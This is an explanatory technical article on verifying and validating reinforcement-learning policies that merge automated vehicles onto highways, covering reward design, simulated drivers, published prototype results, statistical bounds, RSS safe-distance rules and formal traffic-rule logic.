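# Verification and validation of learned highway-merge policies for automated vehicles

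## What is a learned merge policy, and what do verification and validation mean?

A learned merge policy is a computer program that controls how an automated vehicle joins highway traffic from an on-ramp. Several times a second, it takes in the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and outputs a decision about speed, steering or both. Engineers train the policy through reinforcement learning instead of writing its rules by hand. They run a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable weights, through simulated merges and adjust the weights until its decisions earn a high score.

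Researchers have published many such policies, often with high success rates in simulation. Showing that one could drive with no human ready to take over requires two further kinds of checking, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must always or never do. Validation means checking that the specification and the system are adequate for real use.

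### The anatomy of a merge

The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2012), a US handbook for road designers, divides the human driver's task into five parts. The driver spends about a second steering from the ramp into the acceleration lane, a strip of extra pavement beside the through lanes (the mainline). The driver then speeds up, partly to get a clear view of the traffic. Once the mainline is in sight, the driver looks for a gap between two successive mainline vehicles, and needs a quarter to half a second to sense how fast the vehicle at the back of the gap is closing. The driver matches speed at the same time, because mainline drivers can see the same gaps and may change speed too. The driver then changes lanes or, having found no gap, brakes to a stop before the acceleration lane ends.

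The National Academies' *Design Guidance for Freeway Mainline Ramp Terminals* (2012) describes two shapes for the lane. A parallel-type entrance adds a full lane that narrows only over about its last 90 m, while a taper-type entrance narrows steadily into the mainline. US design policy assumes that a vehicle merges about 5 mi/h (2.2 m/s) slower than the traffic. When a ramp is too short to reach that speed, drivers merge more aggressively and leave part of the lane unused, for fear of being trapped at its end.

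Merging is much harder than lane keeping. A car keeping its lane can nearly always handle uncertainty by slowing down a little, but a merging car must move over before its lane ends. It also starts at a different speed from the vehicles it must fit between, and their drivers react to it. Wang and Chan (2018), in *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space*, point out that a mainline driver may brake or change lanes to let the car in, or may speed up to keep it out. Stopping, the usual fallback for a cautious automated vehicle, is hazardous during a merge. The Colorado Driver Handbook, in an extract printed in Work Truck's *Safety Tip* (2017), advises against stopping in the acceleration lane unless it is absolutely necessary.

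For example, suppose a merging car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and mainline traffic at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Braking at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2*b*, so at 4 m/s² the car needs 78 m to stop. To join the traffic, it must then accelerate from rest to 30 m/s. At 2 m/s², which the National Academies give as the 85th percentile of drivers' maximum comfortable acceleration, that takes 15 s and 225 m. A mainline car covers 450 m in that time. The vehicle behind therefore gains 225 m on the merging car, and its driver has to brake unless the gap was at least 225 m, or 7.5 s, when the merging car began to accelerate.

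| Speed on entering the mainline | Time to reach 30 m/s | Distance covered | Ground lost to a car at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 2.5 s | 69 m | 6 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 s | 125 m | 25 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 s | 200 m | 100 m |
| 0 m/s | 15 s | 225 m | 225 m |

The ground lost grows with the square of the speed difference, so merging at nearly matched speed leaves much more room for error than merging from rest. A long lane doesn't help much either. The National Academies report that 85% of vehicles merge comfortably within 375 m and that lanes over 425 m bring no improvement. On a 375 m lane, a driver who wants enough room to stop and then regain traffic speed needs 303 m for the two manoeuvres, which leaves 72 m, or just under three seconds, to recognise that there is no gap.

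### How often human drivers crash while merging

Good official crash figures exist, but none isolates merging. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the yearly compilation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists 556,309 vehicles that were merging or changing lanes when they crashed, in crashes involving one or two vehicles. Of these, 838 were in fatal crashes, or 1.7% of all vehicles in one- or two-vehicle fatal crashes. Another table lists 321,184 crash-involved vehicles on entrance or exit ramps, 913 of them in fatal crashes. The two counts overlap, so they should not be added together. An older local study, cited by the National Academies, found that 36% of ramp crashes on urban interstates in Northern Virginia happened as drivers entered the freeway. None of these sources counts attempted merges, so they can't provide a human crash rate per merge, which would be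 the most useful benchmark for an automated vehicle.

Some engineering papers repeat a much higher figure that cannot be right. They put merging accidents at nearly 300,000 a year, 50,000 of them fatal, but NHTSA recorded 37,654 fatal crashes of every kind in 2023. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the figure to the US Department of Transportation but cite a law firm's blog. Ibork, Won and Das (2026) repeat it in *Z-Merge*, but they also state that about 1.7% of traffic deaths occur during lane changes or merges, which is consistent with the official table.

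Rear-end collisions are the most common type of crash at expressway entrances, according to Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook*. Some happen on the ramp, when a driver watching the mainline hits the car in front.

### Reinforcement learning, seen through a merge

Lin and colleagues trained their merge policy in a simulator, a program that moves virtual vehicles along a virtual road in steps of a tenth of a second. Each simulated merge attempt, called an episode, starts with the car on the ramp, 100 m before the merging point, travelling at 22 to 27 m/s. The episode ends when the car stops, collides or gets 100 m past the merging point.

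The state is what the policy receives at each step. Here it consists of eleven numbers: the merging car's distance to the merging point, its speed and its acceleration, plus the distance and speed of the two nearest mainline vehicles ahead and the two nearest behind. The action is what the policy returns, here a single acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s². The policy doesn't control steering because the car follows the ramp; Wang and Chan make the same simplification. The policy is the function from state to action, here a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The network has about 5,000 weights, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about what the car will do by reading them.

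The reward is a number that scores each step. A completed merge earns +1, a collision −1 and a stop −0.5. Smaller penalties apply along the way for jerky acceleration, for sitting off-centre in the gap and for making the vehicle behind brake. Training does not maximise the reward of the next step alone. It maximises the expected discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ = 0.99. Each second of delay thus shaves about 10% off the value of an eventual success, which puts mild time pressure on the car without any explicit penalty for slowness. One network, the critic, estimates this sum for a given state and action. A second, the actor, is the policy itself, and the training program nudges its weights in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. A little random noise in the actions makes the car try things it would not otherwise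 have tried. Lin and colleagues trained for 1.5 million steps, which is about 42 hours of simulated driving.

Other designs use different rewards. Ibork and colleagues control many vehicles at once and represent the merging deadline in the reward as a penalty that is negligible early in the acceleration lane and rises steeply towards its end.

A reward assigns values to outcomes, so a policy can maximize it without meeting a safety specification. In the scheme of Lin and colleagues, ignoring discounting and small penalties, a successful merge earns 1, a collision −1 and a stop −0.5. Suppose a car must either stop or attempt a merge that ends in a collision with probability *p*. The attempt has an expected reward of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, which is greater than −0.5 whenever *p* is below 0.75. An optimal policy for this reward would therefore accept a 70% chance of a crash to avoid a certain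 stop. This choice may rarely arise, because the car can usually slow down and merge behind, but the reward doesn't rule it out.

Stopping also ends the episode, so the simulation never includes the hard part, which is getting moving again. Mainline vehicles appear with probability one half in each second. If the gaps between them did not change before the ramp, about one in 128 would be eight seconds or longer, and a stopped car that needed a gap that long would wait about four minutes.

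### The simulated drivers

A formula called the intelligent driver model very often controls the mainline vehicles. It sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed *v*, its gap *s* to the vehicle in front, and the rate Δv at which it is closing that gap. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the model to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways.

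acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²]

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and *d* is the gap the driver wants. This gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance covered in the time headway *T*, and an allowance that grows when the vehicle is closing in on the one ahead. The constants *a* and *b* are the driver's ordinary acceleration and comfortable braking. Treiber and colleagues use T = 1.6 s, a = 0.73 m/s² and b = 1.67 m/s². On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes and the vehicle settles at v₀. When the actual gap is smaller than *d*, that term makes the vehicle brake.

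Suppose a car merges at 25 m/s, 30 m in front of a vehicle doing 30 m/s. With those constants, v₀ at 120 km/h and s₀ at 2 m, the desired gap is 118 m and the formula gives braking of 11 m/s². If the merging car held its speed, braking at only about 0.4 m/s² would avoid a collision. The formula overreacts by design, because Treiber and colleagues wanted simulated drivers to brake early and hard enough never to crash. It also contains no reaction time. These choices are sensible for studying congestion in a single lane, the model's original purpose, but they make the simulated drivers around a merging car exceptionally quick to react and make room.

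### From policy to vehicle

A merge policy is one part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Usually, perception turns sensor signals into a list of nearby vehicles, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a manoeuvre, and control turns that choice into throttle, brake and steering commands. The merge policy does the planning. In Lin and colleagues' design it also handles prediction, because the network goes straight from current positions and speeds to an acceleration. The design assumes that perception and control are perfect, so the car knows the exact state of every vehicle within 200 m and the acceleration it requests takes effect at once. The second assumption matters because the same team had earlier found that policies trained on such simplified motion could do much worse once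 the simulation included realistic vehicle dynamics.

An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which it should work. The simulator's settings are an implicit ODD for this policy: a taper-type ramp, a single mainline lane, a limit of 65 mi/h, moderate traffic, and no other vehicle ahead on the last 100 m of the ramp. The last condition rules out one of the two ways in which the Manitoba handbook expects rear-end collisions to happen, because there is no car in front. Heavy trucks would need their own study, because research cited in the National Academies' design guidance found that they need acceleration lanes about 1.8 times as long as the recommended minimum.

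A policy at this stage is a prototype. It works in a limited set of tests but lacks the evidence needed for approval or unsupervised use. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave guaranteed safety to future research.

### Passing verification and failing validation

Lin and colleagues count a merge as a success if the car clears the last 100 m with no stop and no collision, "regardless of braking by the main-road vehicles". A policy being verified against this specification might pull out at 20 m/s, 12 m in front of a car doing 30 m/s, and hold its speed. The simulated driver behind brakes instantly at 9 m/s², the simulator's emergency limit. The gap shrinks by 5.6 m and then holds at 6.4 m, above the 2.5 m at which the simulator registers a collision. The merging car has neither stopped nor collided, so the policy passes verification if every other merge also succeeds.

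Treiber and colleagues put human reaction times at around one second. If a person is driving the car behind, the gap shrinks from 12 m to 2 m in that second. Even if the driver then brakes at 9 m/s², matching the merging car's speed takes another 5.6 m of gap, so the cars collide with a speed difference of about 8 m/s (29 km/h). The policy has not violated the specification, but it fails validation because the specification left out the demands a merge places on other drivers, and because the simulated drivers could meet demands that real ones cannot.

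The training reward discourages this behaviour only weakly. Just over a second of emergency braking by the car behind reduces the reward by about 0.33, while a completed merge adds 1. One repair would be a specification that limits how hard anyone else may have to brake, though somebody would have to choose the limit and the reaction time it assumes. Running another million episodes in the same simulator would not reveal the fault, because the driver behind would brake in time in every episode.

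## What have the published prototypes shown?

Published merge policies complete most of their simulated merges, and the best complete about 99%. Five prototypes from 2025 and 2026 show the current state of the work. None has driven a real vehicle, and only one completed its standard test of 1,000 episodes without a collision.

### From reward penalties to cost limits

The early policies expressed safety only through the reward. The one that Wang and Chan used in 2018 has three parts: a penalty for hard acceleration or braking, a penalty that grows as the car gets closer to the vehicles at the front and back of the gap, and a term for speed. It has no separate term for a collision. Training fits a function Q(s, a), which estimates the long-run reward of applying acceleration *a* in state *s*. Finding the best acceleration could mean searching over every possible value, so Wang and Chan gave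 the function a shape that makes the search unnecessary:

Q(s, a) = A(s) × (B(s) − a)² + C(s)

Small neural networks compute A, B and C from the state. Because A is always negative, Q peaks at a = B(s). The car applies that acceleration. Wang and Chan report that the car learned to merge safely, smoothly and promptly in simulation. A year later, Lin, McPhee and Azad used a separate penalty for collisions.

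The size of such a penalty is hard to choose. If the collision penalty is too small, the car takes risks, and if it is too large, the car may never leave the ramp. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, tried to avoid the choice by keeping a separate account for danger. Their policy selects one of five manoeuvres twice a second (move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on), and a conventional controller turns it into steering and acceleration. A reward still scores safety, speed and completed merges. A separate cost counts collisions, manoeuvres likely to end in a collision or at the end of the lane, and pointless manoeuvres such as steering back towards the ramp after merging. Training maximises the expected reward on the condition that

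expected discounted cost ≤ η

where η is a limit set in advance. In practice, the training program maximises the reward minus λ × (cost − η). It raises the multiplier λ while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The engineer therefore chooses a tolerable cost, and training finds the penalty weight that goes with it.

Hand-written rules set the limit, η, between 0 and 0.1 based on traffic density and the passenger's risk preference, which ranges from 0 to 100%. For example, a density of 0.57 and a preference of 45% give a limit of 0.0595. A passenger who prefers aggressive driving gets a looser limit, though people in the surrounding cars share the extra risk.

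Li and colleagues trained the policy for half a million steps in highway-env, a lightweight driving simulator. The mainline vehicles follow the intelligent driver model, and the merge zone is only 70 m long. The final system also has a shield, which replaces manoeuvres that it predicts will cause a collision. Li and colleagues tested this system in 400 episodes at each of three traffic densities, counting an episode as a success if the vehicle reached the goal safely with an accumulated cost below 0.5. The system succeeded in 99.0% to 99.5% of episodes and collided in 0.3% to 0.5%, which is one or two collisions at each density.

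It is less clear whether the cost limit itself prevented collisions. In heavy traffic, adding the limit to the same learning algorithm, with no shield, cut collisions from about four in 400 to about one and roughly halved the average cost, from 0.44 to 0.23. But PPO, a different algorithm with no cost limit, matched the full system's collision rate in heavy traffic. In medium traffic, PPO had about seven collisions to the full system's two. If the two policies were equally safe, nine collisions would still split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

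### Low on average, unprotected in a given state

A penalty makes collisions less attractive without ruling them out. Lin, McPhee and Azad's reward, for example, favours a merge over a stop at any collision risk below 75%. In general, if waiting is worth B, a successful merge A and a collision −C, attempting the merge has the higher expected reward when the probability of a collision, *p*, satisfies

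p < (A − B)/(A + C)

A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero as long as a successful merge is worth more than waiting. With A = 60, B = 50 and C = 320, an optimal policy would still merge at any collision risk below 2.6%.

A limit on average cost has a different weakness, because it applies to all episodes combined. Suppose a collision costs 1, nothing else has a cost, and the limit η is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, a policy that collides at random in 1% of episodes meets this limit. So does a policy that always collides in one situation that makes up 1% of episodes, such as a mainline driver speeding up to close the gap, and never collides otherwise. If that situation is five times as common on a real road, the second policy's collision rate is 5%. The average itself is also uncertain, because training uses a neural network's estimate of the cost rather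 than the true value.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a cost limit and an adjustable multiplier as a comparison for their own method. It avoided collisions in only 57.1% of simulated merges. Training with a cost limit therefore does not guarantee a low collision rate. The result is weak evidence of the best that cost limits can achieve, however, because researchers often tune a comparison method less carefully than their own.

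In June 2026, Yan and colleagues proposed a framework that combines a heavy collision penalty with explicit rules. A collision carries a penalty of 320, about as much as the car could earn in a perfect episode of 320 steps. The car earns reward for speed only while it keeps a safe distance, calculated from reaction time and maximum braking. A table of rules acts as a shield, rejecting manoeuvres that would break those distances. When the table rejects the first choice, up to 11 neural networks, each trained on a different set of permitted manoeuvres, supply another. Because the rules also apply during training, the car had no collisions while learning to merge. A standard policy trained on speed and collision penalties alone crashed in almost every training episode.

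The tests used CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator, with a random mix of aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. In ten runs of 100 merge episodes, the framework had no collisions and merged successfully in 89.8% of episodes. The standard policy avoided collisions in 97.3% of test episodes but merged successfully in only 59.3%, so a low collision rate may only mean that a policy rarely merges.

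The merges were also slow, because Yan and colleagues capped the car's speed at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and started the surrounding traffic at 5 to 6 m/s. At the car's maximum braking of 6 m/s², stopping takes about 8 m from 10 m/s but 75 m from 30 m/s. The policy received the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, so the tests did not include sensor errors.

### Vehicles that cooperate

Two of the prototypes control many vehicles at once, so that automated vehicles on the mainline can help open a gap. In Z-Merge, by Ibork and colleagues, a roadside unit divides the road into three zones and broadcasts each zone's average speed and density, along with the queue lengths. The automated vehicles share one set of neural networks, trained on their pooled experience. At each step, the networks select a lane change, an acceleration, a target gap of 5 to 20 m, or no change.

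In *Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each automated vehicle keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every neighbour. The score starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.8 after one cooperative act or falls to 0.2 after one uncooperative act. Below 0.4, the vehicle pursues only its own reward. Above 0.4, it gives its neighbours' rewards more weight as the score rises, and at 0.8 those rewards make up two thirds of the total. Training starts in light, fully automated traffic, then adds simulated human drivers and more traffic in stages.

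Both rewards, as published, treat danger oddly. Pan and colleagues' reward has no separate collision term. It subtracts 1 when the vehicle ahead is less than 4 m away, and 1 for every metre per second by which the speed differs from 30 m/s. The penalty for driving at 28 m/s is therefore twice the penalty for following another car at 3 m.

Z-Merge penalises collisions at −1. But when a neighbour in the target lane is closer than 12 m, the safety term is −12/D, where D is the distance in metres. At 6 m the term is −2, twice the collision penalty. A squashing function then compresses the values to −0.96 for the 6 m distance and −0.76 for the crash, so the crash is still penalised less. The code may differ from the formulas, and a crash can reduce the reward in other ways, such as by blocking traffic. Even so, the collision penalty alone does not show how strongly these systems were trained to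 avoid collisions.

Both teams used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and Ibork and colleagues added MOSAIC, which simulates the radio links. In Z-Merge's main test, a mainline vehicle arrives in each lane every second on average, compared with one every ten seconds in the heaviest traffic that Pan and colleagues tested for collisions.

With 60% of vehicles automated, 93.25% of ramp vehicles in the Z-Merge simulations merged without stopping or colliding, and 2.66% of the automated vehicles had a collision. With 5% automated, the figures were 16.46% and 6.27%. The success rate counts every vehicle on the ramp, including those controlled by the simulator's human-driver model, so it describes the whole traffic system more than the learned policy. Ibork and colleagues also tested a controller that adjusted gaps but never changed lanes to help. Its collision rate was 0.07%, but 59% of ramp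 vehicles merged successfully. The paper does not report how many episodes these figures come from.

For each setting, Pan and colleagues simulated five hours of traffic with each of ten random seeds. In the heaviest traffic, 180 vehicles an hour entered from the ramp, giving about 9,000 merges per setting. When every vehicle was automated, the collision rate was 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for vehicles following fixed merging rules. They did not report a success rate.

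These collision figures should be treated with caution. With only simulated human drivers, the rate was 10.5%, far too high for a real on-ramp. Either the simulated drivers are much more dangerous than real ones or the count includes near misses, which is possible because the paper uses "collision" and "conflict" for the same figures. The text also gives 1.2% as the collision rate, while the table lists it as the *reduction* in that rate. If the table is correct as written, the full system performed worse than all three of its stripped-down versions.

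### Corrupted observations

Real sensors and radio links produce errors, and a merge policy that receives a wrong position can brake unnecessarily or pull out into another car. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained four cooperating vehicles to cope with such errors. They used a modified version of highway-env with a single mainline lane, a ramp and no simulated human drivers. The reward combines a completion bonus, a speed term and a collision penalty, but the paper does not give the size of the penalty.

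A second learning program, the adversary, corrupts the data one vehicle receives about a neighbour. The errors it introduces average 9.1 m in position and 3.5 m/s in speed, and the adversary earns reward whenever the vehicles lose reward. To counter it, each vehicle has a network that uses a memory of recent observations to flag implausible jumps and estimate the true values. This network reduced the average position error to 3.4 m. Over 1,000 episodes, it missed 412 of 9,708 faults and raised 37 false alarms.

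With the adversary active, protected vehicles had a collision rate of 12.5%, against 22.9% for unprotected ones. Vehicles trained and tested without faults had a rate of 11.3%, so the protection prevented most of the extra collisions that the errors caused. The rates are high even without faults, partly because Shi and colleagues deliberately made the task difficult, with tight spacing, widely varying initial speeds and vehicles that accelerate differently. Results also varied between training runs. The best of six protected policies collided in 2.4% of tests without faults and 10.4% of tests with random faults. Shi and colleagues do not state how many episodes these rates are based on.

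In one experiment, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary against vehicles that had been trained only with random errors. The vehicles' average reward fell from −1.26 to −4.91, but their collision rate also fell, from 21.2% to 18.4%. This is probably because the adversary could reduce the reward more by delaying the vehicles than by making them crash. Engineers who test a policy by searching for low rewards may therefore find traffic jams but miss collisions.

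### What a clean test can establish

The main results do not rank the five systems, because the roads, traffic and definitions all differ.

| Prototype | Simulator | Size of test | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | highway-env | 400 episodes at each of three densities | 99.0–99.5% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Yan and colleagues | CARLA | 1,000 episodes | 89.8% | None |
| Ibork and colleagues, 60% automated | SUMO and MOSAIC | Not stated | 93.25% | 2.66% of automated vehicles |
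| Pan and colleagues, all automated, heaviest traffic | SUMO | About 9,000 merges | Not stated | 2.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, adversarial faults | Modified highway-env | Not stated | Not stated | 12.5% |

The zero is the easiest of these figures to misread. If a policy's true collision rate is *p*, the probability that N independent episodes all pass without a collision is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

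p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were any higher than this, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the rate. A clean run of 100 episodes gives a bound of 3%, and a clean run of 1,000 gives 0.3%. When a test does include collisions, the bound is higher. Two collisions in 400 episodes, the result that Li and colleagues report in medium traffic, give an observed rate of 0.5% but an upper bound of about 1.6%.

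For a fleet that makes 500,000 merges a week, a collision rate of 0.3% would mean 1,500 collisions a week. That rate is an upper bound, so the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But 1,000 episodes without a collision are not enough to reliably distinguish a policy that would crash 1,000 times a week from one that would never crash.

Lowering the bound to one collision a week would take 1.5 million collision-free episodes. A merge takes about 11.5 seconds in Li and colleagues' tests, so this would be about 200 days of simulated driving. That is fairly easy to get, because engineers could split the simulation between many computers.

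The second limitation is that the bound covers only the kind of traffic in the test, and running more episodes would not change that. Yan and colleagues ran a harder version of their merge test, in which some nearby cars force a lane change when the automated car comes close. Their framework then had collisions in 4.6% of merges, about 15 times the upper bound from the ordinary test. That bound was still correct for the ordinary test, where no cars cut in like that. The formula also does not measure how well any simulated traffic represents a real highway.

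The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent tests of one policy. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from different random starting points, as the six training runs by Shi and colleagues show. If each of the ten runs in CARLA used a newly trained policy, then 0.3% is a bound on the average across the ten. Each policy would have only 100 clean episodes, which gives a bound of 3%.

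### What the researchers claim

Most of these papers compare learning methods and do not claim that their policies are ready for the road. A few hundred episodes in a simple simulator can be enough to show that one method learns faster or merges more often than another. A deliberately difficult test with a 12.5% collision rate can also help with this comparison.

The researchers also list much of the missing work. Li and colleagues want to test their policy against large amounts of real driving data, and they note that their vehicle model ignores friction and inertia. Shi and colleagues suggest adding safety verification. Pan and colleagues name deceptive vehicles, more varied human drivers and other road layouts as open problems. Yan and colleagues plan to add perception as a step toward real-world experiments. The closest they have come to such experiments is a moving driving simulator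 with a virtual-reality display, in which ten people drove for comparison. Li and colleagues compared their policy with a person who drove using the arrow keys on a keyboard.

A few published claims go further than the evidence. Ibork and colleagues call Z-Merge suitable for high-speed driving, but they base this on computing time, which averages 11.7 milliseconds per decision. Li and colleagues suggest that their method could allow training on real roads because the policy takes fewer unsafe actions while learning, but the trained policy still collided once or twice in every 400 simulated merges.

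## What exactly must a safe merge guarantee?

Verifying that a merge policy is safe requires a written definition of "safe" that is precise enough for a computer to check. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a poorly written specification may leave only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at a junction. On an acceleration lane, standing still is also hazardous.

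Definitions of a safe merge differ widely. Besides their 12 m threshold for neighbours in the target lane, Ibork and colleagues penalise a vehicle that would hit the one ahead within 1.2 s if both kept their current speeds. Two cars at equal speed would never collide under this assumption, so one could merge 13 m in front of the other at 30 m/s without any safety penalty. A widely used formula for safe following distance gives 103 m for the same merge.

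### The safe distance, term by term

The formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The formula is meant to give a distance at which the rear car can always stop in time, even if the front car suddenly brakes hard.

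After a merge, the rear car is the mainline car, travelling at *v*ᵣ, and the front car is the merging car, travelling at *v*_f. Suppose the merging car brakes. For a response time ρ, the mainline driver has not yet reacted and might even be accelerating, at a rate of up to *a*. In that time the mainline car covers *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ. It then brakes at *b*_min, the weakest braking that the rule expects of it, and needs another (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b*_min to stop. Meanwhile the merging car brakes at *b*_max, the strongest braking that the rule allows for, and stops in *v*_f²/2*b*_max. The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances:

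d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. *b*_min is lower than a car's physical limit because the rule expects firm but comfortable braking from the driver behind.

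This example assumes a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time, and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. A mainline car at 30 m/s covers 31 m before its driver reacts and 128 m while braking from 32 m/s, or 159 m in all. A merging car at 22 m/s stops in 30 m, so the mainline car has to be about 129 m behind. If the merging car has already reached 30 m/s, it stops in 56 m and the required distance falls to about 103 m.

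### Dense traffic leaves no room

At 1,800 vehicles an hour in one lane, a vehicle passes every two seconds on average. At 30 m/s the average spacing is 60 m, so mainline drivers already follow each other much more closely than the rule allows. The merging car also needs a safe distance to the vehicle ahead, which at matched speeds is another 103 m. With 5 m for the car itself, the gap must be at least 211 m long. If vehicles arrived at random, about 3% of gaps would be at least this long.

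A merging car doesn't encounter many gaps either. At 22 m/s beside traffic moving at 30 m/s, it meets a new gap every 7.5 s, or two or three along a 375 m acceleration lane. At 30 m/s, it stays beside the same gap all the way. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) describes a trade-off in which merging early and slowly improves the chance of finding a gap but disturbs the traffic more and raises the risk of sudden braking and crashes.

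Different assumptions change the distance a great deal. These figures are for two cars at 30 m/s.

| Assumption | Distance behind the merging car |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 103 m |
| Rear driver responds in 0.3 s | 70 m |
| Rear driver responds in 2 s | 152 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 159 m |

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes the 0.3 s response time from earlier research as an example value. It may suit an automated car, but the driver behind a merging car is usually human. Even the shortest distance in the table is longer than the 55 m of clear road in an average gap. A policy that strictly followed any of these versions would have to refuse nearly every merge in dense traffic.

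A much weaker rule is possible because the car in front is the automated one, and its designer controls when it brakes. If it merges at 22 m/s and never goes slower, the mainline car behind it only has to slow to that speed. The mainline car gains 9 m during the response time and 12.5 m while braking, so a gap of 22 m is enough instead of 129 m. But the shorter gap is safe only if nothing forces the merging car to brake. If the vehicle ahead of it makes an emergency stop, the merging car must either hit that vehicle or brake in front of a driver who is too close to stop.

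### Who must yield

RSS treats the mainline as the route with priority. A car on the ramp is safe as long as it could still stop before entering the mainline, even after accelerating for the response time. From 22 m/s, with the values above, it needs 95 m to do this. If it is closer than that, it must have a safe distance in front of the next mainline car. Once it has merged at that distance, the mainline driver must respond to it despite having had priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this principle "right of way is given, not taken". They argue that a car without priority should be able to enter whenever the car with priority can stop in time, because otherwise it could not merge in dense traffic.

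Traffic law is less exact. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) studied the German rules for on-ramps in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. Mainline traffic has the right of way on a motorway. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, giving way means not proceeding if this might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. But Germany's zipper rule requires drivers in a continuing lane to let vehicles from an ending lane in, one at a time. Esterle and colleagues conclude that the two rules contradict each other, because the regulation does not make the zipper rule an exception to the right of way. A driver may not force a zipper merge, and after a collision the two drivers often share the blame.

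"Abruptly" has no numerical definition. Suppose a car merges at 22 m/s, 22 m ahead of a mainline car at 30 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s². It matches the mainline car's speed after 4 s, by which time the gap has shrunk by 16 m. The mainline driver has not had to brake, but is now 6 m behind the merging car at 108 km/h. A human judge could decide whether this counts as giving way, but verification requires a limit set in advance on distance, braking or both.

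### Traffic rules as logic

One way to remove such ambiguity is to write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time. Its basic operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". Esterle and colleagues write each rule in the form "always, if this premise holds, then this conclusion holds". Their rule for a safe lane change is

always (changing lanes → safe distance to the vehicle behind)

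where the arrow means "implies". Exceptions go into the premise. German law generally forbids passing on the right, for example, but vehicles in an acceleration lane may go faster than the mainline, so the premise excludes cars in that lane. The engineer then has to define each term as a calculation. For the zipper rule, Esterle and colleagues counted a vehicle as near another within 5 m, and a lane as ending when less than 55 m remained in the German recordings or 20 m in the Chinese ones. They left the right-of-way rule, the central one for a merge, to future work.

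Formal logic can also make a rule look complete when a decision is missing. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) requires a "safe gap" in its formula for entering an urban junction but does not specify the gap's size. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues drew on court decisions as well as statutes to make German motorway rules precise in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff note in *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge* that rules meant to cover every situation become large formulas that are hard to plan with, and they simplify these formulas by dropping the parts irrelevant to the current situation.

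Esterle and colleagues also checked their rules against recordings of human drivers at merges in Germany and China. Only about 1% of the German vehicles and just over 2% of the Chinese ones broke the zipper rule, but roughly one lane change in four did not leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind, assuming a reaction time of 1 s. These results therefore don't support treating every breach of the formal distance as a near-crash. The drivers may have been taking real risks that seldom end badly, or relying on cooperation that the formula leaves out, and the number of breaches alone is not enough to tell which.

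### Finishing before the lane ends

A car parked on the ramp satisfies every rule about safe distance. Computer scientists therefore distinguish safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, survey the languages available for both. In the simplest, linear temporal logic, only the order of events matters, so "eventually merged" would allow a car to wait for an hour. Other versions add deadlines in seconds or limits on measured quantities such as speed. A merge has a deadline in space, which order alone can express:

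(not at the end of the lane) until merged

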